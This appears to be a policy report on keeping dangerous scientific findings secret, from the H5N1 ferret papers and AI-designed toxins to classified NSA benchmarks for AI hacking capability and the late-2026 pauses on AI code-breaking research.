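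### The bird-flu papers, 2011 and 2012

In late 2011 two research groups submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. Both had made versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his paper to the British journal *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his to the American journal *Science*.

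The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups but did not know how sensitive the results were until the groups submitted their manuscripts. Classification would have been awkward by then, because Fouchier worked in the Netherlands and had already announced his main result at a conference in Malta.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services passed on this recommendation, although it had no authority over publishers and had failed to talk another journal out of publishing a sensitive paper. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*,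 *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle, provided the government created a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

The department explored the idea and decided it was not feasible for these papers. Somebody would have had to store the details, vet scientists from many countries and punish anyone who passed the information on. The idea also posed a diplomatic problem, because countries supply flu virus samples under an international agreement and expect to share in the benefits of the research. If the United States restricted the results, some of those countries might stop sending samples.

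In February 2012 a World Health Organization panel recommended full publication. At the end of March the NSABB reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's, after further revision, by 12 votes to 6. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that surveillance systems could make much use of them soon.

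The members had also heard a classified briefing and seen unpublished data about the virus, so outsiders cannot fully judge why the majority changed its mind. The split is a good argument against a born-secret rule for biology. Eighteen experts with the same manuscripts, briefing and access to the authors could not agree on whether one paper was dangerous. A scientist working alone would have found it even harder to know whether a new result was legally secret.

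Both journals published the research. *Nature*, which had commissioned its own risk assessment, announced that in future it would not consider removing key details from papers or limiting access to them. *Science* still favoured an international system for sharing sensitive results with people who needed them.

In March 2012 the government issued a policy meant to catch such research earlier. Agencies had to review the work they funded on certain pathogens and toxins, and could ask researchers to remove details voluntarily, classify the work or end the funding. NIH found 785 projects involving the listed agents and judged ten to be of concern. But the policy did not cover privately funded research, and its short list of agents and experiments would have excluded many AI studies anyway.

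### Export licences for a scientific paper

The Dutch government had a stronger legal tool in its export rules. The health minister, Edith Schippers, said Fouchier needed an export permit to send the detailed information outside the European Union, according to *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Fouchier at first planned to publish without one. A government spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied, and the government granted the permit in April 2012.

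Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court as a matter of principle. European export rules exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier argued that his work qualified, although at other times he had described it as aimed at preventing bird flu or finding vaccines. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013, but an appeals court annulled that ruling in July 2015 because the centre already had its licence and so had no reason to sue. In an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the Dutch biosecurity specialist Koos van der Bruggen said the common view was that scientists still had to ask for a licence. Anyone who objected would have to sue before applying.

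The licence requirement was the rule in the bird-flu affair that came closest to the born-secret doctrine. It applied because of the subject of the information, and no official had to classify anything first. But it was much narrower, since Fouchier could discuss the details with colleagues in Rotterdam without a licence and could share them with everyone once he had one.

American export rules cover many of the same pathogens and also exempt fundamental research. However, the Congressional Research Service points out that research loses the exemption if the government insists on reviewing papers for national security before publication. Foreign scientists in the same American laboratory might then need licences to see the results. A funding agency that asks for even a mild review can therefore trigger much stricter controls.

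### The drug-discovery exercise of 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines. Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, a government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to give a conference talk on how others might misuse such technology. The company's staff had never considered the question. To prepare, they took a model that normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic and had it look for toxic ones.

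In less than six hours, on the company's own server, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included known chemical weapons, some of which were not in the training data, and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. Nobody made the molecules to test these predictions. A weapon-maker would also have to find a way to manufacture one, which is often the hard part. Even so, the exercise is good evidence that a company can quickly produce alarming information out of curiosity, with tools it already owns.

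Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez. They withheld details of the method from readers but let the journal's reviewers see them. Ekins writes in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez reviewed and approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut details the authors had thought safe. The process took five months, and the journal released the paper by mistake before telling the authors.

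No American official seems to have had a say before publication, although NIH grants helped pay for the company's software. Afterwards, Ekins heard from the White House, the Defense Department and the FBI, among others. If the subject had been nuclear weapons, the company's staff might have needed security clearances to keep their own results.

The authors' cuts offered limited protection, because similar software was freely available and the main idea fits in one sentence. Publishing that idea warned other drug companies, but it also showed anyone with bad intentions that the approach was worth trying. Ekins himself later asked whether publication "should have even happened".

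### AI-redesigned proteins and DNA orders

Scientists usually order DNA from companies, many of which use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2023, while preparing for a workshop, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used AI tools to redesign a well-known toxin so that its sequence looked different but its predicted structure stayed much the same. Virtually all the redesigned versions got past the screening at four companies, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

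Greg McKelvey, who led biosecurity work at the National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop. Horvitz recalled him saying, "You probably don't want to distribute this." The team followed his advice, though it was not binding.

The team then followed a practice from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw often keep it quiet until there is a fix. For ten months they worked confidentially with screening companies and biosecurity organisations. They extended the test from one toxin to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses, and generated about 70,000 variants. The original screening programs differed widely in performance, and some caught almost none of the variants most likely to work. The updated versions caught nearly all of these. Around July 2024 the team told DNA companies worldwide about the flaw and where to get the new software.

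Nobody made the redesigned toxins, so it is unknown how many would have been poisonous. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools of the time might not be good enough to keep a protein working while evading the updated software. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reported that the updated software was still effective against widely used design tools, but that better ones could defeat it.

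When Horvitz's team wrote up the original study for *Science*, some of the government agencies and other experts advising them wanted full disclosure so that people could build defences, while others wanted as little detail as possible. The journal rejected the first version because it was too vague to reproduce, and reviewers asked for some of the sensitive material. The team then proposed that a body outside government hold this material and decide who could see it. *Science* accepted the arrangement and published the paper in October 2025.

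### How tiered access works

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, keeps the withheld data and code. A researcher who wants access states their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that, among other things, forbids them to disclose the material. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the rules provide for releasing the material once the danger has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment from the team pays for the system.

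Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS described the tiers in Microsoft Research's *Ideas* (2025). One contains the redesigned protein sequences. A more sensitive tier adds whether the screening software caught each sequence, and another contains the code for the whole process. The screening results are sensitive because a long list of candidates is far more useful to an attacker once someone has marked the ones that get through. A weapons designer's "correct" beside one of Claude's answers is sensitive for much the same reason.

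IBBIS assumes that most applicants with a good reason should get access. If it refuses, it lists its reasons and invites the applicant to respond.

| | Tiered access through IBBIS | Ordinary classification | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it secret | The authors, with the journal's agreement | An authorised official | The statute, on the born-secret reading |
| Who can see it | Researchers whose request passes review | People with a clearance and a need to know | People with the right clearance and a need to know |
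| Main force behind it | A signed agreement | Government rules, backed by criminal law in some cases | The Atomic Energy Act's penalties and injunctions |
| An outsider who finds the same thing independently | May publish it | May publish it if the government has no hold on it | Has created a secret |
| When it ends | When the danger has passed | Normally after ten years, and at most 25 with some exceptions | Only when officials declassify it |

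The agreement binds only the people who sign it. Anyone who rebuilds the process from open-source tools has no obligation to IBBIS and can publish the results. Alexanian accepts that the withheld material would only make an attacker's work easier, so the system slows people down but does not keep the knowledge from everyone.

Tiered access also solved part of the problem that American officials had failed to solve in 2012. IBBIS had to protect one data set, its costs were covered in advance, and no country was threatening to hold back virus samples. But leaks are still hard to punish, since anyone who breaks their promise faces at most a lawsuit. The team used the same arrangement for its 2026 study, which is modest evidence that it is workable. *Reducing AIxBio Risks*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, goes further and proposes tiers for access to the biological AI tools themselves.

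### Government tests and system cards

Governments that test AI models on biology and chemistry tend to publish the scores but keep the questions private. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, reported that several models did about as well as people with PhD-level training on more than 600 of its private questions. It did not publish the questions or name the models. That December, it and the American institute that later became CAISI published a joint report on tests of OpenAI's o1 in biology and other subjects.

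These bodies wrote many of their own questions, so they can withhold them, and the American government could classify the ones it wrote. CAISI has much less control over a company's findings because it depends on agreements with developers. A company can publish any result that isn't covered by an agreement or a classification decision.

Developers have therefore published more about biology than about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's system card of May 2025, which left out NNSA's nuclear results, described a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic published this number but withheld the plans, and neither decision required an official's approval.

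California has since put some limits on that freedom. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may remove details to protect public safety, national security or trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the cuts as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. The rule is sensible because a company can easily call an embarrassing result dangerous. Companies that withhold their own findings face no general prohibition like the one that bars federal officials from classifying information to hide a mistake.

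Voluntary withholding worked well in the protein study because the people who found the flaw wanted to fix it. They could share it quickly with companies in several countries. Classification would have kept it from most of the foreign firms and many of the American engineers who had to update the software, and would probably have left more DNA companies exposed for longer.

The government had a statute to use against *The Progressive*, but it would have little legal basis for going to court against an AI researcher who refused to cooperate. Suppose that a private American researcher, with no federal money, uses an AI model to find a dangerous change to a virus and decides to post it online. Directive 189 does not apply, officials have no basis for classifying the work, and the export rules exempt most published information. A federal law against distributing instructions for weapons of mass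 destruction applies only if the person distributing them intends them to be used for a violent crime or knows that a particular recipient plans to use them for one.

Experts at a Federation of American Scientists meeting on AI and biology in January 2026 noted that responsibility for preventing such cases is split among agencies, jurisdictions and companies, and that much of the innovation happens outside government. They favoured several layers of defence, including safeguards on models and checks on the supply of biological materials. Checks on DNA orders do not depend on secrecy, because a would-be attacker who has the knowledge still needs the DNA. These checks were largely voluntary for decades, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, an October 2026 article, describes growing political support in Washington for making them binding.

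## Classified benchmarks for frontier models under Executive Order 14409

In 2026 the US government became more secretive about testing AI models for computer hacking than it had been about testing them for biology. An executive order in June made the tests classified, and officials then decided not to publish the unclassified rules for using them.

### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examines companies' models under voluntary agreements. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

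By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could measure capabilities that safeguards would otherwise block.

The new agreements also "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that CAISI would test the models in such environments, but the announcement's wording means only that it could. Classified testing lets evaluators ask secret questions, as in the nuclear tests of Claude.

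### The text of the order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had refused to sign an earlier draft in May, hours before the planned ceremony, because he feared it would slow American companies. The draft gave the government 90 days with a new model, and the final order gives it 30. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference.

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Secretary, the NSA's director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. (A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models.) The process also sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons does not count towards the threshold.

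The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The wording does not make clear whether the director sets the general threshold, judges each model against it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes both, which is probably how the process works in practice.

Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own result. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read the order as leaving the decision about what to share to the NSA's director (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), but the order's grammar suggests that all three officials decide jointly.

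The other task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold, give the government access to a covered model, and help select "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen their own security. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so if they had it for a month, the public could wait two months after officials first saw it. Many accounts, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), instead describe the government's access as starting 30 days before public release.

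The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These mainly protect the company, whose most valuable property could leak from a government computer. But the order does not limit the nondisclosure terms to the government.

Nobody may read Section 3 as authorizing a compulsory licence or clearance before a model's release. Just Security pointed out that the President could not lawfully have created such a requirement, because the order cites no statute that would allow it. This limit applies only to Section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export law. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

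The order's wording is voluntary, so a developer can refuse to hand over a model, but the NSA can still designate it. "You can't decline the label," Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The label carries no legal duties by itself, so its effect depends on how customers and other officials respond to it.

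### The export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict a model without using the new process. Its export-control letter led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

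The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards, but the company considered them minor and common to other models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the letter's breadth unprecedented. The department later allowed named trusted partners access. It ended the restrictions on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

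The NSA is responsible for judging the most capable models, including Mythos 5. During the dispute, parts of the agency temporarily lost access to it because of another department's decision.

The benchmark makes information secret without restricting the product, whereas the directive restricted two products but classified no information, so Anthropic could say publicly what had happened.

The directive probably made the voluntary process harder to refuse in practice. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI accepted this as the quickest route to a wider release but did not want it to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI released the models widely on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the release. Officials were also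 pressing Meta to submit its models, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

Critics with quite different politics call the result a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as an involuntary approval regime in practice, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* interprets the Anthropic directive as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the government had, in effect, taken a rival's best models off the market. Its managers must have been aware of this, though OpenAI never said that it felt threatened.

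### An unclassified framework that nobody published

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. The order does not classify it, and officials do not claim that it is classified. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the White House would not necessarily make something public just because it was unclassified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials briefed a larger group of companies on the final version, and companies they did not invite had to rely on leaks.

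The fullest leak of the framework is in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limits on employee access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

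The limits on employees could be expensive, since AI companies use their newest models for their own programming and research. The limits give companies another reason to wait until a model is almost finished before submitting it. By then, staff may have used it for months. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that earlier proposals for regulating AI had already overlooked such internal use.

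The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is understandable for models that people have already downloaded. But a company could also publish a new open-weight model that is as good at hacking as a covered one, with no review under the framework. Some developers of open-weight models worry instead that customers will prefer closed models because the government appears to have approved them.

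On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" based on a statute, according to MeriTalk (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). In September, a coalition urged Trump to publish the existing framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked, among other things, whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). By then, Trump and six AI companies had signed another voluntary accord (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). That accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight at the companies, so it does not provide the missing public framework.

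### Did CAISI stop publishing?

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He supported the NSA's new role but asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, because outside researchers and companies build on its work.

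CAISI did publish again, with *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese open-weight model. The cover is dated 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have finished the assessment more than five weeks after the *Journal*'s report. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then five months old.

This rules out a complete and lasting ban. CAISI even included hacking scores for American models, among them Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. But officials may still have told CAISI to stop publishing separate reports on new American models. The GLM-5.2 assessment would not have broken that rule, because its subject was a foreign model that anyone could already download, and the American models appeared only for comparison.

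### Reports of rejected models

It is unclear how much testing the NSA does under the new order. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August that the agency wants "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cautioned that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully operating or that any company had submitted a model.

A much stronger claim appeared on 6 December. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. According to the article, the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and the arrangement is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". (The article is mainly about the government's request that companies pause some work related to code-breaking.)

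VandeHei does not name the models, attribute the claim to anyone or explain what "rejected" means. The claim may partly refer to known events, since the government pulled back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and delayed GPT-5.6. If there were other cases, their legal basis is unclear, because Executive Order 14409 does not give anyone the power to reject a model. Officials could have made a request that the company chose to accept, or the Commerce Department could have sent another private export letter. The report is a credible sign that the NSA has real influence over releases, but it does not establish how many models the government has stopped.

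### What classification covers

Government officials wrote the benchmark and the NSA wrote its assessment of the model, so both documents meet the government-control condition for ordinary classification. The model does not, because a private company made it with its own money. An NSA finding that a model can break into a certain kind of network may therefore be classified while millions of people use the same model.

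During a review, the government might hold a copy of the weights on its own machines, and an official could argue that the government "controls" that copy. This argument is weak because the company still owns the model, has other copies, and lent this one on terms meant to protect its property. The argument would be stronger if the government had trained its copy further on secret data, but then only that copy would contain the secret.

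| Item | Status | What could stop a company from discussing it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Classified | The rules for people with clearances |
| Threshold | Reportedly classified | The same rules |
| The government's assessment of a model | Classified where officials decide so | The same rules, or nondisclosure terms if the company gets an unclassified summary |
| The framework | Unclassified but unpublished | Any confidentiality terms the company accepted |
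| The company's own test results | Not classified | Normally nothing, unless they draw on classified information |
| The model | Not classified | Nothing in the order |

The order does not make clear whether a designation is secret too. Officials have some reason to hide it. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57 percent and Opus 4.8 at 38 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. If people learned that Mythos Preview was a covered frontier model and Opus 4.8 was not, they could guess roughly where the secret threshold lay, and each further designation would narrow the range.

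### How a secret result binds a developer

Suppose the NSA finds that a company's new model is unusually good at attacking the control systems of water plants, and classifies the finding. Only employees with clearances and a need to know can read it. They sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement and may not explain the finding to uncleared colleagues, who probably include most of the engineers able to fix the problem. A manager could order a new safeguard without giving the reason, but the engineers would have trouble designing or testing it. NNSA avoided this difficulty in its work with Anthropic by writing guidance that uncleared staff could read. Executive Order 14409 does not require the NSA to do the same.

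The company could not warn a water utility that uses the model, or tell an outside researcher that a reassuring result they had published was wrong. It also could not tell investors, because securities rules keep classified information out of public filings. Similarly, a developer whose model passed every test could advertise the result only if officials agreed to release it.

Nondisclosure terms can restrict more than classification does, because a contract can cover unclassified information and people without clearances. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the framework was expected to include such terms. The usual penalty for breaking a contract is a lawsuit, but a developer that broke these terms might also lose its place in the programme and some goodwill among officials who can restrict its exports.

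The company remains free to run its own tests and publish what it finds, even if its conclusion matches the NSA's. With Restricted Data, by contrast, independent discovery gives no protection on the born-secret reading. But employees who had read the secret assessment would need to be careful, because if the company suddenly published a test of its model involving water treatment plants, readers might guess what the NSA had found.

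### Arguments over secret benchmarks

Publishing a hacking test can be dangerous if a task relies on an unrepaired flaw, because readers can learn where to attack. Finley reported in June that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified government systems, and a detailed account of that exercise would show readers how to break into them. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the NSA has also tested how well Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. If the agency built benchmark tasks from that work, publishing them would show those governments what to repair.

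Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test, deliberately or by accident, and so raise its score without making it more capable. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 offers some evidence that this happens with public tests. Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private, it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 got 42 percent on that test and Opus 4.8 got 61 percent, while on a well-known public test they got 75 and 87 percent. The two tests contain different kinds of tasks, so the wider gap on the private test does not prove that GLM-5.2 was trained on the public one.

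However, CAISI's private test is not classified. CAISI hid the tasks but published a description, the method and the scores. The danger of cheating therefore justifies hiding the questions but not every result. It may also justify hiding the exact threshold, since a developer might train a model to score just below it. Classification is easier to defend for tasks that would expose real systems or the NSA's methods.

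The main argument against the process is that nobody outside it can catch mistakes. In the proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Even honest testers can get misleading scores. CAISI disclosed that GLM-5.2's results on mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without a special prompt supplied by Z.ai, and that CAISI's scores on the well-known software test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Readers can allow for these differences because CAISI published them. In a classified test, a similar choice about how to run the test could move a model across the threshold without the developer learning why.

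Davis Wright Tremaine adds that officials can widen or narrow their review without telling the public. A company outside the process might then spend a year building a model without knowing whether it would be covered. But the framework lets developers ask in advance, which helps those that can get an answer.

Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments before officials make a final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. This is a practical way to get a second opinion without publishing the tests. But the centres would be less independent of the government than of AI companies, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. They would also have to fit their checks into a review of at most 30 days.

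Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would reveal nothing about hacking. The Center for American Progress gives an extreme example of what officials could do if the criteria stay secret. They could secretly give an advanced model to one political party's national committee before an election and refuse it to the other party's. There is no evidence that they have done this. But early access to a powerful model is valuable, and the NSA's test questions can be protected without hiding who gets that access.

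## The NSA and AI code-breaking research in late 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two new attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found on cryptographic algorithms, and the US government apparently raised no objection. By December the NSA had reportedly asked three AI companies to pause such research and had drafted rules that could require security clearances for it. The companies had made their discoveries with their own models and money, in a field that has no born-secret law.

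### The July results

The first attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a website or message is genuine. NIST was considering HAWK as a future standard because quantum computers may one day break most of the signature schemes now in use. Experts had studied it for two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage fees to find a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematics. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack but did not know whether anyone could find one.

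The new method recovers the secret key of a small version of HAWK in about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, or roughly 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. But HAWK's designers would have to double its key size to restore the intended security, which would cancel out many of its advantages.

The second attack was on a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the Belgian design that the United States chose in 2000. The full version of the cipher scrambles data in ten rounds. Mythos attacked a variant with seven, as academics often do to judge the full cipher's safety margin. The best earlier attack of this type had to try 256 values at one stage and look each one up in a huge table. Mythos found a calculation that gives the same result for all 256, so one lookup is enough. With some other savings, this made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. The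 attack still can't be carried out in practice, because the attacker would first have to get 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their own choosing encrypted with the secret key.

The Anthropic researchers who ran these projects were not experts in the field. Mythos came up with the AES attack in a week, and two people then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because it runs from start to finish on a computer. Expert confirmation is therefore valuable, as it was for the Livermore bomb design. A company may have a promising attack for weeks before it knows whether the attack works, and the NSA's cryptographers could probably tell the company sooner.

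Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of both results to the US government and some companies. It then published the papers and a benchmark that lets outsiders measure how well AI models break ciphers. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw that immediately affected real systems, and suggested that academia, government and industry work out the answer together.

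### The reported pauses

Companies and officials were already discussing that problem in private. VandeHei reported, without naming sources, that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

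The public learned of the pauses piecemeal. On 30 November, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Chen had warned in an internal message that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and had told staff to keep any such work need-to-know. OpenAI declined to comment, and at that point the instruction looked like the company's own decision.

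On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted the companies to leave further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to a summary of the Times report by Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Three days later, Reuters cited sources who said that Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and that Google had almost stopped its own in November. Geo News reprinted the Reuters report as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Constantin (2026) pointed out in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that nobody had previously reported the Google pause.

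These accounts are not fully consistent. VandeHei could not tell whether all the companies had paused. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, dates the NSA's order to the week of its public warning but also says Anthropic stopped in October. The Reuters dates are more plausible, since the Times also described a request made some weeks earlier.

Whatever Anthropic had paused, on 30 November it released new research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind HAWK and several of the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Claude had found a theoretical attack with no practical consequences for today's systems, though Anthropic said it lowered long-term confidence in some kinds of lattice. The company had first shown the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. Perhaps the work was already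 finished when the pause began, or officials were worried only about cryptography already in use.

### The warning and the joint statement

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA's guidance instructed these operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies but that the government does not approve for those networks. The NSA did not say in the guidance that anyone had broken these methods.

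Officials had to warn people without telling foreign code-breakers where to look. They named no flaw, so Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the warning was about Anthropic's lattice research or something else. Investors could not tell either, and bitcoin lost more than a fifth of its value. By Saturday a US official was telling Axios that "people don't need to hoard food" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*).

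That day, 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and have always existed. The companies said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027.

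The statement does not mention a pause, a request from the NSA or any proposed rules. The omission is only weak evidence that there were none, because the companies had consulted officials closely on what to disclose. The companies also argued at some length that their testing was the best way to give defenders time, which suggests that somebody had questioned it.

### The rules Reuters reported

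Reuters' two sources described three proposals. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see any significant code-breaking finding first. Companies would have to limit how far their commercial users could go in looking for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The NSA had shared the proposals with AI companies, but Reuters could not establish whether the agency meant them as formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement.

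| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Claude found the attacks on HAWK and weakened AES | Anthropic's published papers |
| Anthropic and OpenAI found flaws in cryptography now in use and told the government | Public statements by both companies; federal agencies confirm that AI companies made such disclosures |
| Both companies are limiting their models' help with new attacks | The joint statement |
| OpenAI told staff to stop code-breaking research | An internal message reviewed by The Information |
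| The companies told officials they could plausibly break encryption | Unnamed sources, in VandeHei's report |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused at the NSA's request | Unnamed sources, in the Times and Reuters |
| The NSA has drafted rules | Two unnamed sources, in Reuters |

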